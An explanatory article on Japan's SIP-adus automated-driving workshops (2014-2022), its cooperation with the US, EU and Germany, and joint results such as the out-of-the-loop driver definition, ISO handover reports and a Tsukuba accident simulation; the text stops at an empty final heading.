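# The SIP-adus Workshops and Japan's international cooperation on automated driving

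## What were the SIP-adus Workshops, and why did Japan hold them?

The SIP-adus Workshop was an international conference on automated driving that the Japanese government organised every autumn from 2014 to 2022. Engineers, academics and officials, most of them from Japan, Europe and North America, compared their research and plans, first in public talks and then in closed discussions. Six of the nine meetings took place in Tokyo, two online and the last in Kyoto.

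The conference was part of SIP-adus ("Automated Driving for Universal Services"), a Japanese research programme that began in June 2014 and had a second phase from 2018 to 2022. It belonged to the Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP), the Cabinet Office's fund for research that spans several ministries. The *SIP Results Report* (2018) lists the programme's social aims as fewer road deaths, lighter traffic, travel for elderly people and the revival of rural areas, and its industrial aim as a more competitive car industry. A Cabinet Office pamphlet shows research groups at the National Police Agency and at the ministries for communications, industry and transport. These bodies each control something that an automated car depends on, such as Japan's traffic signals, which the police run.

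SAE International, an engineering society, publishes a scale from 0 to 5 that describes how much of the driving a car does. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a fixed route, and at Level 5 those limits no longer apply. Hajime Amano, in *Summary of Workshop*, his closing slides for the 2018 meeting, called the scale an internationally recognised common language. He also reported that automated driving might not develop in the order of the levels, depending on the vehicle, the service and the surroundings.

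### Why a national programme looked abroad

Japanese carmakers sell all over the world, and their cars must meet the rules of each country where they are sold. If other governments settle those rules first, a Japanese company may have to redesign a system that already works at home. Amano, who was president of ITS Japan, an organisation that promotes intelligent transport systems, argued in the programme's report on its first phase that cooperation therefore had to start very early in development. He noted that the time between research and sale was shrinking, which left less room to harmonise rules afterwards.

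In *International cooperation activities*, a chapter of SIP-adus' final report, Manabu Umeda of the University of Tokyo wrote that Japan had to take the initiative in standards and regulation to keep its car industry competitive. International cooperation became one of the four pillars of the second phase, in which Umeda coordinated joint research.

What Japan could bring to such a conference depended on how SIP-adus had divided the work at home. The programme spent public money on problems that companies shared and did not set out to build a national self-driving car. It left most in-vehicle technology to the companies, which intended to compete on it. In *Looking Back upon SIP-adus History*, his memoir of running the programme, Seigo Kuzumaki calls the shared problems the cooperative areas. He admits that nobody had marked them out neatly at the start, and each company drew the line between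 cooperation and competition in a different place.

Maps were hard to agree on. Advanced automated cars need detailed three-dimensional maps, and making separate ones would have been a great burden for every carmaker. But mapping companies made their living by selling map data and did not want to give it away. The parties agreed on the minimum set of road features that an automated car needs and treated mapping them as shared work. Such ideas came out of weekly meetings of people from nearly all the carmakers. Kuzumaki recalls that everyone at the meetings spoke as an individual and nobody kept minutes.

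Some of the shared problems also required government involvement. Amano wrote that a road map with live information on signals and traffic is possible only if companies and public agencies build it together. Such problems also suited an international meeting, because experts from rival firms could compare how drivers respond to a warning, or what a traffic signal should transmit to a car, without revealing their employers' software.

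### Aims and organisers

Megumi Funahashi of NEDO, the public agency that managed the programme's contracts from 2017, set out five aims for the workshop in the final report by SIP-adus:

- to tell people overseas about the results of Japanese research;
- to share the latest news of development abroad;
- to build a network among developers in Japan and overseas;
- to pass what they learned on to people in Japan;
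- to train leaders who could act internationally.

The aims do not include agreeing on standards or regulations. The workshop had no power to adopt either, and anything it achieved on them had to pass through other bodies.

Both programme directors came from Toyota. Hiroyuki Watanabe, a senior technical executive, took the post at the end of 2013. Having a programme led by a director from private industry was new to the ministries and, by Kuzumaki's account, made them nervous. When Watanabe fell ill in 2015, Kuzumaki stood in for him and spoke at that year's workshop as acting director. He formally succeeded Watanabe after his death in March 2016, and was still giving the programme's keynote speech six years later in Kyoto.

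Amano chaired the working group on international cooperation. He moderated the session on regional projects from 2016 to 2018 and summed up the discussions at the end. Takahiko Uchimura, of the same working group, was program organizer in 2016 and 2018.

### How a meeting ran

A Japanese minister or senior official welcomed the guests, and officials from the United States and Europe then described their own policies. Two days of plenary sessions covered the themes one at a time, each with a moderator and usually four to nine speakers. In a typical year, 50 to 60 people spoke, about half of them from overseas. Each theme also had a breakout workshop, where invited experts could discuss the talks in more depth.

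Each subject had a theme leader, a Japanese expert who ran international cooperation on it throughout the year. The leaders met foreign researchers at conferences abroad and brought them to Japan in the autumn to speak at the workshop. They also steered the breakout discussions. In 2017 all seven breakouts ran at the same time, so participants could learn what the other six groups had discussed only from the leaders' reports to the full meeting afterwards. The workshops also included posters and, in some years, test rides. The science minister, Masaji Matsuyama, took one in 2017 after giving his speech.

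That year's human factors theme, documented in SIP-adus (2017), is a good example. Human factors is the study of how drivers, passengers and other road users understand and respond to automated vehicles. The theme leader, Satoshi Kitazaki of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, moderated a plenary session with nine speakers. Six came from abroad, including Natasha Merat of the University of Leeds, Daniel McGehee of the University of Iowa and Peter Burns of Canada's transport ministry. Three Japanese researchers then presented the three parts of SIP-adus' own project. Makoto Itoh studied how information about the system changes drivers' behaviour when they take back control. Toshihisa Sato studied how to assess a driver's state during automated driving, and how well the driver handles the car after taking over. Tatsuru Daimon studied communication between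 automated vehicles and other people on the road.

The breakout workshop focused on Itoh's part, particularly what users know and believe about the system they are driving. After sharing related research, the participants split into groups for and against educating and training users. The opponents wanted designers to develop displays and controls that work without any training. The meeting did not settle the question, and Kitazaki's group decided to take it to the regular talks between the European Union, the United States and Japan, where human factors experts had only just begun to look at it.

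A year later, according to SIP-adus, the human factors breakout group was ranking problems for the next five years, and the organisers meant to use the ranking to choose research topics for the second phase. Amano traced the three parts of the original project to the first workshop, in 2014. In human factors, at least, the discussions influenced what Japan decided to study.

### From Tokyo to Kyoto

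The first meeting took place at the United Nations University in Tokyo on 17 and 18 November 2014. In its announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Workshop on Connected and Automated Driving Systems*, the government promised to unveil the details of its new research plan there. The schedule in SIP-adus' *Program* had five themes:

- Dynamic Map, a layered digital road map with links to live data;
- Connected Vehicles, which exchange data by radio with each other and with the roadside;
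- Human Factors;
- Impact Assessment, which at that point meant mainly effects on safety and traffic;
- Next Generation Transport, which covered automated public transport and small vehicles for elderly or disabled people.

The breakout workshops had two and a half hours on the second afternoon.

In 2015 the conference moved to the Tokyo International Exchange Center on the city's waterfront, grew to three days and added cybersecurity as a sixth theme. The 2016 meeting added a session on regional projects and field operational tests, which are large trials in real traffic, because Japan was about to open such a trial to foreign companies. According to *Trilateral workshop EU-US-Japan*, an account on the European website Connected Automated Driving, participants had moved over three years of discussion from exchanging information to better understanding each other's approaches.

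By 2018 Amano saw attention moving from whether the technology worked to how regulation, the weighing of benefits and harms, and public acceptance would shape its spread. He named safety assurance, the methods for showing that an automated system is safe enough for the road, as the highest priority. It got its own session in 2019. That year impact assessment lost its separate session, and next generation transport shared one with the field tests. In 2020 impact assessment returned, and the organisers renamed next generation transport "Service and Business Implementation" to emphasise getting buses and freight services running.

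Attendance at the 2022 Kyoto breakout sessions shows that the experts' interest had shifted toward safety assurance and human factors. SIP-adus' *Final Result Report* (2023) counts 57 of the 159 participants in safety assurance, 30 in human factors, and 14 in Dynamic Map, which had been the first thematic session in 2014.

### What the online meetings gained and lost

The pandemic moved the 2020 and 2021 workshops online. The 2020 workshop had one day of live reports on Japanese projects, then two days of recorded talks by international experts, but no breakout workshops. The organisers brought the breakouts back in 2021, spread over the days before and after the plenary. To suit participants in Europe and America, the human factors group met from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. Japanese time. The connected vehicles group also met around midnight and let the public watch. SIP-adus counted 134 general viewers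 and called the session a great success.

The organisers thought that going online had widened the workshop's reach. More than 1,000 people watched each year, about twice the usual audience, and according to the final report by SIP-adus, nearly 45% of participants in 2021 were new to the workshop. But the survey results in the SIP-adus report on Kyoto put newcomers at 39% in 2021 and 34% in 2020, compared with 42% in 2018, when everyone had to travel to Tokyo. Going online therefore probably did not raise the share of newcomers, though it may well have raised their number, since the audience had about doubled.

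Participants agreed that they could not understand one another as smoothly or as deeply online as in person. After the pared-down programme of 2020, the organisers concluded that the breakout sessions were worth keeping. SIP-adus noted that speakers in one 2021 plenary session found it so hard to talk among themselves that they had to use the breakout session for introductions.

The general audience does not seem to have minded much. In 2020, 47.5% of survey respondents were "very satisfied", the highest share of the five years from 2018 to 2022 and well above the 41% for Kyoto. Most viewers would never have been invited to a breakout, so they probably lost little without them, but for the invited experts those discussions were a large part of the reason to come.

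The 2022 workshop in Kyoto returned to the old format. It ran from 11 to 13 October, with a panel for invited guests on the evening before. Amano moderated the panel, in which American, European and Japanese experts looked back on nearly ten years of work. The public plenary took place at Doshisha University on 11 and 12 October, and the closed breakouts at a hotel on 13 October. The SIP-adus event page gives the dates as 11 to 13 October, while its recordings page gives 10 to 12 October, which matches the sessions recorded: the panel and the plenary, but not the breakouts.

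### Who came

Sources disagree on attendance at the 2014 workshop. The final report by SIP-adus gives 420 participants from nine countries. But a Cabinet Office planning paper for the following year, *2nd SIP-adus Workshop on Connected and Automated Driving Systems 2015*, gives 372, made up of 96 breakout participants, 57 invited guests, 212 general visitors and seven journalists. The Cabinet Office's official summary of the 2015 meeting, *2nd SIP-adus Workshop 2015*, gives 420 people from nine countries for that year. Most likely the final report listed the 2015 figures under 2014, and 372 is the better number for 2014.

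The *SIP-adus Workshop 2016 Summary Report* (Uchimura, 2017) counted 425 people from 17 countries at the 2016 workshop. The European transport organisation ERTICO counted 365 people from 11 countries in its *3rd sip adus workshop on connected and automated driving systems*. Neither source explains its counting method, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The table uses the organisers' figures.

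| Year | Dates | Place | Participants | Countries and regions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 17–18 November | Tokyo | 372 | not given | Cabinet Office |
| 2015 | 27–29 October | Tokyo | 420 | 9 | Cabinet Office |
| 2016 | 15–17 November | Tokyo | 425 | 17 | Uchimura |
| 2017 | 14–16 November | Tokyo | 477 | 16 | SIP-adus |
| 2018 | 13–15 November | Tokyo | 516 | 17 | SIP-adus |
| 2019 | 12–14 November | Tokyo | 511 | 23 | SIP-adus |
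| 2020 | 10–12 November | online | 1,152 | 29 | SIP-adus |
| 2021 | 9–10 November | online | 1,075 | 23 | SIP-adus |
| 2022 | 11–13 October | Kyoto | 487 | 18 besides Japan | SIP-adus |

Attendance in person levelled off at about 500 after 2018, although the final report describes growth every year up to 2019. In 2018, by Amano's count, 88 of the 516 participants (17%) came from abroad, compared with 36 of the 64 speakers and moderators (56%). In the breakout sessions, the foreign share was 36%. The workshop therefore let a mostly Japanese audience hear foreign experts without leaving Japan, which fits the aim of informing people at home at least as well as the aim of informing people abroad.

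Some of those experts came back repeatedly. Steven Shladover, a researcher on automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, moderated the session on next generation transport in 2014 and 2016. He spoke about effects on traffic and energy use in 2017 and about automated trucks in 2018. Jane Lappin spoke in two sessions of the first workshop, when she was a program manager at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center. She was working for the Toyota Research Institute when she moderated the next generation transport session in 2017. She spoke about regional projects at the 2022 workshop in Kyoto.

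Fewer speakers came from the rest of Asia. Singapore's Land Transport Authority sent a speaker in several years, and Keqiang Li of Tsinghua University in Beijing spoke in 2018 and 2021 but cancelled his talk in Kyoto. In the survey after that last meeting, one participant asked whether an audience from Japan, the United States and Europe was enough, and another would have liked to hear about China and Singapore.

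## How did the workshops connect with official cooperation with the United States, the EU and Germany?

Some of the foreign speakers had other official business in Tokyo. Kevin Dopart of the US Department of Transportation, who spoke at the workshop in 2018 and 2019, also co-chaired a group in which American, European and Japanese officials and researchers compared their work on automated driving. The group regularly met in Tokyo around the time of the workshop, so members could attend both on one trip.

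Japan had three official cooperation arrangements. It exchanged information with the United States and the European Commission together. It ran joint research with Germany, and each country paid for its own part. It also worked with the Commission alone to put Japanese researchers in touch with European projects that already had funding and plans.

### The three-way talks

The talks grew out of agreements on intelligent transport systems, which use information technology in road traffic. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *International Intelligent Transportation System Research Activity Overview* (2015) dates the agreement between the United States and the European Commission to January 2009, the one between the United States and Japan to October 2010, and the one between Japan and the Commission to June 2011. That same month, a joint steering group replaced the separate two-way groups.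 *History of Japan's Technology Cooperation with Europe and the United States*, by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), shows that the ministry's Road Bureau signed for Japan. The early research with the United States covered data that cars collect as they drive and methods for evaluating traffic technology.

Automation was added later, in October 2012, when the steering group approved the Automation in Road Transportation (ART) Working Group. The working group first met in Washington in January 2013, nearly two years before the first SIP-adus Workshop. *European Union* (Fischer, Machek and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US Department of Transportation, lists six areas that the group picked out in 2013 for possible joint work: connectivity, digital infrastructure, human factors, roadworthiness testing, evaluation of benefits, and reliability and cybersecurity.

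Five of the six areas correspond to themes of the SIP-adus Workshop, where digital infrastructure was called "Dynamic Map" and evaluation of benefits was called "impact assessment". Amano called the ART group the key platform for international cooperation and wrote that SIP-adus chose its own areas in discussion with foreign counterparts. The workshop therefore largely followed an agenda the three sides had already drawn up. The exception was roadworthiness testing, since safety assurance did not get its own session in Tokyo until 2019.

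The two were also close because some of the same people took part in both. The transport ministry provided the Japanese co-chair, but eight of the ten Japanese members whom Fischer and colleagues list came from SIP-adus, among them Amano, Uchimura and Kitazaki. All six American members worked for the Department of Transportation or its agencies. The European side had five Commission officials and five people from companies, research institutes and ERTICO. South Korea, Australia and Canada could send observers.

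The group met alongside other organizations' conferences. For 2018 it planned meetings in Washington in January, Vienna in April, San Francisco in July and Tokyo on 16 November, the day after the SIP-adus Workshop ended. In the same volume as Amano, Norifumi Ogawa of Mazda, who followed connected vehicles for SIP-adus, listed 11 such meetings between October 2015 and July 2018, including three held alongside the workshop in Tokyo. Travel was expensive, so some members joined by telephone or online.

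The group could share information, compare methods and write papers. It could also recommend that governments coordinate their research or harmonise their approaches, but it could not oblige them to. Binding vehicle regulations had to go through WP.29, the UN forum in Geneva where governments agree on them.

Even voluntary work sometimes stalled. The subgroup on digital infrastructure planned 27 interviews in the three regions to find out what people wanted from digital maps. After about a year it had completed three, and it did not know why so few people were interested. The three sides were also at different stages. Maps were one of Japan's most developed subjects, and the country was about to test ones that companies and public agencies had built together. The United States had not decided whether its federal government should be involved. The subgroup gave up on joint products and proposed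 to become a forum for exchanging news, with one reporter from each side.

The subgroup on roadworthiness testing also cut back its plans to cover only truck platooning, in which trucks follow one another closely under linked controls. It drafted a comparison of how each region tested platooning. On connected vehicles, the members confirmed in January 2017 that they would mainly share information.

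The human factors experts used the workshop to get further. Fischer and colleagues report that they chose drivers' understanding of automated systems as the subject of an expert meeting at the 2017 workshop and began their joint work on it there. That year's human factors breakout covered the same subject, probably in part because of the three-way talks.

The United States and the Commission went further without Japan by "twinning" research projects. Each side paid for its own project, and the two teams coordinated their work. Two European and four American projects joined in 2017. Japan made similar arrangements with Germany and the Commission but, according to SIP-adus, its cooperation with the United States relied on continued exchange at conferences.

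### Joint research with Germany

On 12 January 2017, Japan's minister for science and technology policy and Germany's research minister signed a declaration of intent to jointly promote research on automated driving. Experts from the two countries held their first workshop that November, during the SIP-adus Workshop in Tokyo, and had met six times by October 2022.

This arrangement was distinctive because it had a steering committee that could approve joint research plans. The committee brought together the Cabinet Office, Japan's industry ministry, the German ministries for research and for economic affairs, and other agencies. It first met in January 2019, two years after the declaration, and approved work on human factors and on the social and economic effects of automated driving. At its second meeting, in November 2019, it agreed to consider safety assurance and cybersecurity, and it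 approved plans for both in May 2020.

Japan and Germany conducted joint research through national projects that the partners had planned to fit together, so they did not need a common fund. To study social and economic effects, SIP-adus commissioned research from the University of Tokyo and Doshisha University, while the German research ministry supported a consortium led by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) on similar questions. The two teams compared their results and wrote a book together. In human factors, five Japanese institutions worked with five German ones.

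The pandemic disrupted this work soon after it began. The researchers on social and economic effects first met in Berlin in October 2019 and planned to meet again in Japan in March 2020. They worked online instead and next met in person in Kyoto in May 2022.

#### Cybersecurity and SecForCARs

In cybersecurity, the German partner was SecForCARs, one of four projects on the security of connected and automated cars that the German research ministry was supporting. University experts from both countries shared their work on four topics:

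- the security of a car's electronic hardware and internal network;
- ways to specify and verify the security of a whole vehicle made from secure parts;
- methods for observing, recording and analysing attacks;
- the use of real vehicles and decoys to watch attacks as they happen.

They held workshops in July 2021, December 2021 and April 2022, and planned two more by the end of that year.

The Japanese research dealt with attacks on cars that have left the factory. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to detect and handle such attacks, but SIP-adus noted that existing rules did not make clear which attacks a car must detect. The programme therefore wrote guidelines for evaluating intrusion detection systems, which monitor a car's internal network for signs of an attack.

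The researchers began with attacks and weaknesses that others had made public from 2017 to 2020. They picked the cases that affected control of a vehicle and worked out what each would look like on the network. From these they identified 12 kinds of suspicious event, such as a message with an identifier that the network does not use, or a value that differs too much from the previous one. They tried the resulting tests on laboratory benches, with help from carmakers and suppliers, and gave the guidelines to industry organisations.

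They also set up honeypots, decoy devices that let researchers record what attackers do. The decoys attracted what looked like automated malware trying weak passwords, as it would on any device connected to the internet. SIP-adus concluded that the attacker had not recognised the decoy as part of a car, so the experiment had so far shown little about people who target cars. The team planned events where invited hackers would try to break in while researchers watched.

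The German partnership let these researchers exchange information and ideas with German colleagues. The SIP-adus final report mentions no joint publication or standard in cybersecurity, although it reports joint results in the other three subjects.

### Paired projects with the European Commission

SIP-adus and the European Commission's research directorate first discussed cooperation in April 2018. In November 2019 they agreed to pair SIP-adus projects with existing projects in Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time, rather than create new joint ones. This meant they didn't have to negotiate and fund a common research plan, but it limited them to what each side had already decided to study.

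Japanese and European research groups formed three main pairs. In one, human factors researchers exchanged information with HADRIAN, a project on displays and controls for automated cars, and held a joint workshop with it in September 2022. In another, safety experts from SIP-adus and from SAKURA, a project of Japan's industry ministry, began meeting with members of the European project HEADSTART in September 2020 and published a joint white paper with them in December 2021.

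The European partner in the third pair was SHOW, which ran large trials of automated transport services in cities. The University of Tokyo's mobility research organisation and ITS Japan signed a non-disclosure agreement with SHOW in September 2020 and a memorandum of understanding in October 2021. Joint workshops on the practical obstacles to Level 4 services followed in June and July 2022. Pairing existing projects saved the partners from designing new research, but the first of these workshops still came 21 months after the non-disclosure agreement.

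A secretariat on each side kept track of the pairs. The secretariats first met in May 2020 and then every three months to review progress and look for new subjects. Government officials joined them for high-level meetings in March 2021, July 2022 and February 2023. From 2020 the partners issued a yearly status report, and they presented their work together at the ITS World Congress in 2021 and 2022.

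### The people in between

Manabu Umeda, the coordinator of joint research, worked directly under the SIP-adus steering committee. SIP-adus' *Promoting International Cooperation* describes the post as the programme's main point of contact for international cooperation. The theme leaders already knew many foreign researchers, and Umeda built contacts with officials at the US Department of Transportation and the European Commission. When a Japanese expert was looking for a partner, those officials could suggest a researcher or the head of a suitable project.

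Ludger Rogge worked in the European Commission's research directorate, which arranged the project pairs with SIP-adus, and also helped to run the ART Working Group. Fischer and colleagues describe Rogge once as the European lead and once as a facilitator. Rogge also belonged to the human factors subgroup, as did Klaus Bengler of the Technical University of Munich, who coordinated the German side of the joint research in that field. Because the same people took part in several of these arrangements, the week of the SIP-adus Workshop was a convenient time to advance them all.

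### What survived after 2022

These structures depended on SIP-adus and were due to end with it in early 2023. According to SIP-adus, the German research ministry and the Commission's research directorate both urged that cooperation continue. The programme had already prepared a successor, the Mobility Innovation Alliance Japan, an association formed in July 2022 from a network of university researchers that SIP-adus had organised. The alliance co-hosted the Kyoto workshop three months later. SIP-adus hoped that Japanese ministries would use the alliance as their single point of contact for research with foreign institutes.

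The Alliance also adopted the idea of a yearly conference. NEDO's *2025年度成果報告書* (2026) lists the Alliance, ITS Japan and a University of Tokyo institute as the organisers of the Mobility Innovation Workshop in November 2025. Like its predecessor, it had plenary sessions and breakout workshops, but it covered a wider range of topics, with talks on road safety and well-being as well as automated buses. The organisers also invited two young engineers from a bus terminal in Manila, as a step towards including Southeast Asia in a meeting where most speakers had come from Europe and North America.

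Public money still supports much of this work through the third phase of SIP, which covers "smart mobility" in general, with automated driving as only one part. The University of Tokyo and Mobility Innovation Alliance Japan's *Promoting international research collaboration and dissemination activities* (2025) describes new contacts in the Philippines, Malaysia and Australia, and an advisory board of nine foreign and international experts.

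Japan's cooperation with the Commission has continued bilaterally. The Road Bureau of Japan's transport ministry, which signed the 2011 memorandum, met the Commission's research directorate in May 2025 and January 2026 to discuss automated road transport. It is unclear from these meetings whether the three-way ART Working Group still meets. Japanese researchers heard news from the United States in 2025, but at other expert meetings.

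Project pairing has also continued. The University of Tokyo and ITS Japan, the two organisations that worked with SHOW, now have a memorandum with ULTIMO, a European project testing automated public transport in Norway, Germany and Switzerland. The partners compare what passengers need in Japan and Europe, and discuss how many vehicles one remote operator can supervise. In June 2025 the Japanese team visited the trial in Oslo, where the local transport company had cut its planned fleet from 15 cars to five and later received a sixth for free. NEDO records that the test car, whose software had just been updated, braked hard twice at a roundabout because it had missed the second of two approaching vehicles.

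The newer link with Germany is a memorandum that the Alliance signed in November 2025 with Future Mobility Partnership, a non-profit organisation founded by RWTH Aachen University. The Alliance told its academic members that the two organisations would begin with activities that cost nothing. This is a much smaller commitment than the 2019 arrangement, in which the Japanese and German governments approved research plans and funded the teams.

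Funding is also the Alliance's main problem in Japan. NEDO's report considers how international work could continue after the third phase of SIP, and finds that all the foreign organisations it examined relied on some public funding. Many people wanted the yearly workshop to continue, but it takes a lot of preparation and would be expensive to contract out. The report suggests participation fees, sponsors and help from young researchers.

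The EU may become another source of funds. In December 2025 Japan and the EU announced an agreement for Japan to join Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, as an associated country. This would let Japanese organisations take part in projects on much the same terms as EU organisations, so Japanese researchers could join a European project from the start instead of pairing up with it later. At a meeting in February 2026, experts from the Alliance's network discussed using Horizon Europe to support the partnership with Aachen, and suggested automated buses in rural Japan as a subject that might interest Europeans.

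## What did the exchange produce on drivers, vehicle communication and social effects?

The clearest joint result was a paper on what it means for the driver of an automated car to be "out of the loop", which came from the three-way talks on human factors. Researchers often used the phrase, but some meant that the driver had stopped steering and others that the driver had stopped paying attention. When the human factors group discussed the question, its members disagreed too. Natasha Merat led the effort to settle on a definition and invited more experts to join in 2016. The paper had 16 authors from universities, research institutes, the US road safety agency and carmakers including Volvo, BMW and General Motors. Four worked in Japan: Kitazaki, Itoh, and engineers from Nissan and Honda.

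### When is a driver out of the loop?

*The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) defined the driver's state by whether the driver is physically controlling the vehicle and monitoring the driving situation, which includes both the road and the automated system.

| | Monitoring the situation | Not monitoring it |
|---|---|---|
| **In physical control** | in the loop | out of the loop |
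| **Not in physical control** | on the loop | out of the loop |

A driver who is steering on a motorway and following the traffic is in the loop. If she switches on a Level 2 system and keeps watching the road, she is on the loop. When she starts reading messages on her phone, she is out of the loop. If she then switches the system off and puts her hands back on the wheel but keeps reading, she is still out of the loop, even though she is driving the car herself. A car that checks only for hands on the wheel would not detect that she is out of the loop.

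By this definition, a driver who is monitoring the situation must understand what is happening and be able to anticipate what comes next, not just look at the road. An experienced driver on a familiar road does much of this automatically. Merat and colleagues also treated the three states as parts of a continuum. For example, a car may steer itself but let the driver feel the forces through the wheel, which keeps the driver partly involved.

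To measure the driver's state, the group proposed combining two kinds of data. Vehicle sensors can record physical control, such as how soon and how well a driver brakes or steers after automation ends. Cameras, eye trackers, heart-rate monitors and questionnaires can help show how closely the driver was monitoring the situation. Earlier experiments had found that drivers look away from the road more as the level of automation rises. The group ran no experiment of its own. It also set no threshold, such as how many seconds a driver may look away before counting as out of the loop, so two laboratories could adopt the definition and still classify the same driver differently.

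The definition is hardest to apply at Level 3, where the driver may look away but must take over on request. Such a driver is out of the loop by design, so a camera can usefully check only whether the driver is awake and able to notice the request. Merat and colleagues thought some drivers might in practice need to keep monitoring the system to respond in time. They left open whether a driver can safely go straight from being out of the loop to being in it.

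The group's next subject was mental models, which are users' ideas of what a system does. A driver with an accurate mental model can respond quickly by following a familiar rule, while one with a wrong model may misuse the system or trust it too much. Trent Victor of Volvo volunteered to lead the work in 2018, and the group aimed to publish a paper in 2019. In SIP-adus's 2023 final report, Kitazaki said the group was still writing the paper.

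### From experiments to ISO documents

Japanese researchers also took their results to ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, where Japanese and American delegates jointly led work on two technical reports about drivers taking back control. Kitazaki wrote that both reports include results from the first phase of SIP-adus.

The first, ISO TR 21959-1 (2018), sets out a common model of the handover. The handover begins when the system detects that it is reaching a limit and prompts the driver to intervene. The driver then gets ready, intervenes, and eventually regains full control of the vehicle. The model separates the time until the driver intervenes from the time the driver needs to stabilise the car. The distinction matters because a driver may take the wheel quickly and still drive badly for several seconds.

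ISO TR 21959-2 (2020) covers the design of experiments on such handovers. It describes what affects a driver's performance, how to construct test scenarios, what to measure, and how to choose between experimental set-ups. Technical reports give information and advice, so neither document requires carmakers to give drivers a particular amount of time.

In August 2020 a Japanese and a British delegate began leading work on a technical specification for systems that monitor drivers during automated driving. The project had 24 months, but its members could not agree on what to specify. In May 2022 they started again with the more modest aim of writing a technical report.

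ISO was also drafting guidance on the lights and displays that automated vehicles might use to communicate with people outside. An American led that project, and Japanese delegates proposed adding results from both phases of SIP-adus.

### What Japan and Germany studied together

Signals to people outside the car were also one of three themes in the joint human factors research with Germany. Keio University worked with all five German institutions to find out whether people in the two countries interpret such signals differently, and what designers could do about any differences. A single international design could be dangerous if, for example, German pedestrians took a light to mean that the car will wait and Japanese pedestrians took it to mean that the car is about to move.

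For the second theme, Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology and the University of Tokyo worked with Munich and Ulm to study how drivers interact with the system. The third theme was driver education and training, the subject that had divided the 2017 breakout workshop. The teams ran joint experiments on the first two themes and planned to publish papers together. Kitazaki's account of the cooperation includes no results from these experiments, so it does not show whether Japanese and German pedestrians read the signals differently.

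The exchange with the EU was looser. Kitazaki met regularly with the leader of HADRIAN, a European project developing displays and controls that adapt to changes in the road and the driver's condition. Kitazaki also sat on the advisory board of MEDIATOR, another European project, which worked on safer interaction between drivers and automated systems.

By 2021 the human factors experts were considering more than the driver. The organisers of that year's breakout workshop asked each speaker to name the most important problem and what ISO should standardise. According to SIP-adus, the answers included remote operators, passengers, and what a vehicle should do when it cannot continue safely. Some participants doubted that anyone could standardise automated services while so many new companies were entering the business.

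### A common way to describe social effects

Field tests of automated vehicles are expensive and usually small, so researchers would learn more if they could combine results from different countries. The three-way group on impact assessment formed in 2015 to address this problem. It had 40 members by the time Satu Innamaa, of the VTT research centre in Finland, presented its work at the SIP-adus Workshop in *Framework for assessing impact of automation in road transportation* (Innamaa, 2017). Innamaa led the writing with Scott Smith of the US Volpe Center, and Ryota Horiguchi was among their co-authors.

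*Trilateral Impact Assessment Framework for Automation in Road Transportation* (Innamaa, Smith and colleagues, 2018) divides the effects of automation into direct and indirect ones. Researchers can measure direct effects in a field test. These include how often cars brake hard, how much energy they use, and what passengers do with their time. Indirect effects, such as changes in public health, land use and employment, follow from the direct ones, often years later and in combination with other causes.

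One effect can also work against another. Automation could make each kilometre safer but also make travel so comfortable that people take more and longer trips. The extra distance would cancel some of the gain in safety, and a test that measured only crashes per kilometre would not show this. Innamaa and colleagues listed nine ways automation can change traffic, to help researchers find such effects without counting any twice. These include the amount of travel, the choice of route and how other people behave around automated cars. For instance, some pedestrians may jump in front of an automated car for fun to make it stop.

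The framework gives no method for calculating any of these effects, because Innamaa and colleagues did not think one method could suit vehicles as different as a robot bus on a fixed route and a private car on a motorway. They asked researchers instead to describe exactly what they had studied: the type of vehicle and service, the level of automation, the roads and weather, and the share of automated vehicles in traffic. Readers can then judge whether two results are comparable.

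They also recommended a few indicators for each kind of effect, based on a 2017 survey of 77 experts. Because crashes are rare, the safety indicators include near-misses in which two road users come within a set time of colliding. However, the framework leaves that time to each study, so two teams could follow its advice and still count different events as near-misses.

The framework document states that it is not a standard, and its use was voluntary. In Europe, CARTRE's *Societal impacts of automated driving* (2018) based its assessment on the framework's categories and indicators, and Connected Automated Driving's *Impact Assessment Frameworks* still offered the framework for download in 2023.

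The group itself moved on to calculation, and Rakoff (2020) describes its first steps in system dynamics, which models how changes feed back on one another. Smith presented this approach at the 2021 workshop, giving shared vehicle services as an example of a short-term effect and land use as a long-term one.

### The Tsukuba simulation

Japan's main contribution on safety was a computer simulation. Uchida (2018) presented it at that year's workshop in *A Multi-agent Traffic Simulation to Predict the Impact of Automated Driving Systems*. SIP-adus built the simulation to help governments decide how to promote automated driving. It left simulations for designing sensors and control software to the companies, which fitted the programme's division between shared and competitive work.

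The team modelled part of Tsukuba, a city north-east of Tokyo, with an expressway, major roads and old narrow streets. The area measured six by three kilometres (Kitajima, 2018, *Estimation of Detailed Traffic Accident Reduction Effects*). About 500 simulated road users moved through it independently and reacted to one another. The team took the amount and speed of traffic from census data. They gave the simulated people human weaknesses, such as looking away or misjudging a situation, which varied with age and sex, and counted the resulting collisions rather than scripting them.

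The simulation produced 859 accidents when people drove all the cars. The researchers then ran it with increasing amounts of automation. In the most automated case, 75% of vehicles drove themselves at Level 4, and the other 25% had human drivers with automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings. That run produced 156 accidents, 82% fewer. Most of the reduction was in rear-end collisions and accidents in which cars left their lane.

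No run had Level 4 cars sharing the road only with unassisted drivers, so the 82% does not measure the effect of Level 4 alone. It also depends on how often the researchers had simulated drivers make mistakes and how well they assumed the automated systems would work. *Visualizing Effectiveness at Reducing Traffic Accidents* (Ota, Uchida and colleagues, 2021) applied the simulation to several model cities. A later version, in *A Nationwide Impact Assessment of Automated Driving Systems on Traffic Safety* (Kitajima, Chouchane and colleagues, 2022), partly addressed these limitations. It estimated effects for the whole of Japan and compared drivers who trusted the automation too much, too little or about the right amount.

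This estimate cannot be compared directly with crash data from real driverless cars. The robotaxi company Waymo has reported that its cars have fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But it counted only crashes involving its own cars, which share the road mostly with human drivers, while the simulation counted five types of accident among all vehicles in an area where most cars were automated. If a human driver hit a pedestrian and no Waymo car was involved, the simulation would count the crash but Waymo would not.

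### Who benefits, and who accepts it?

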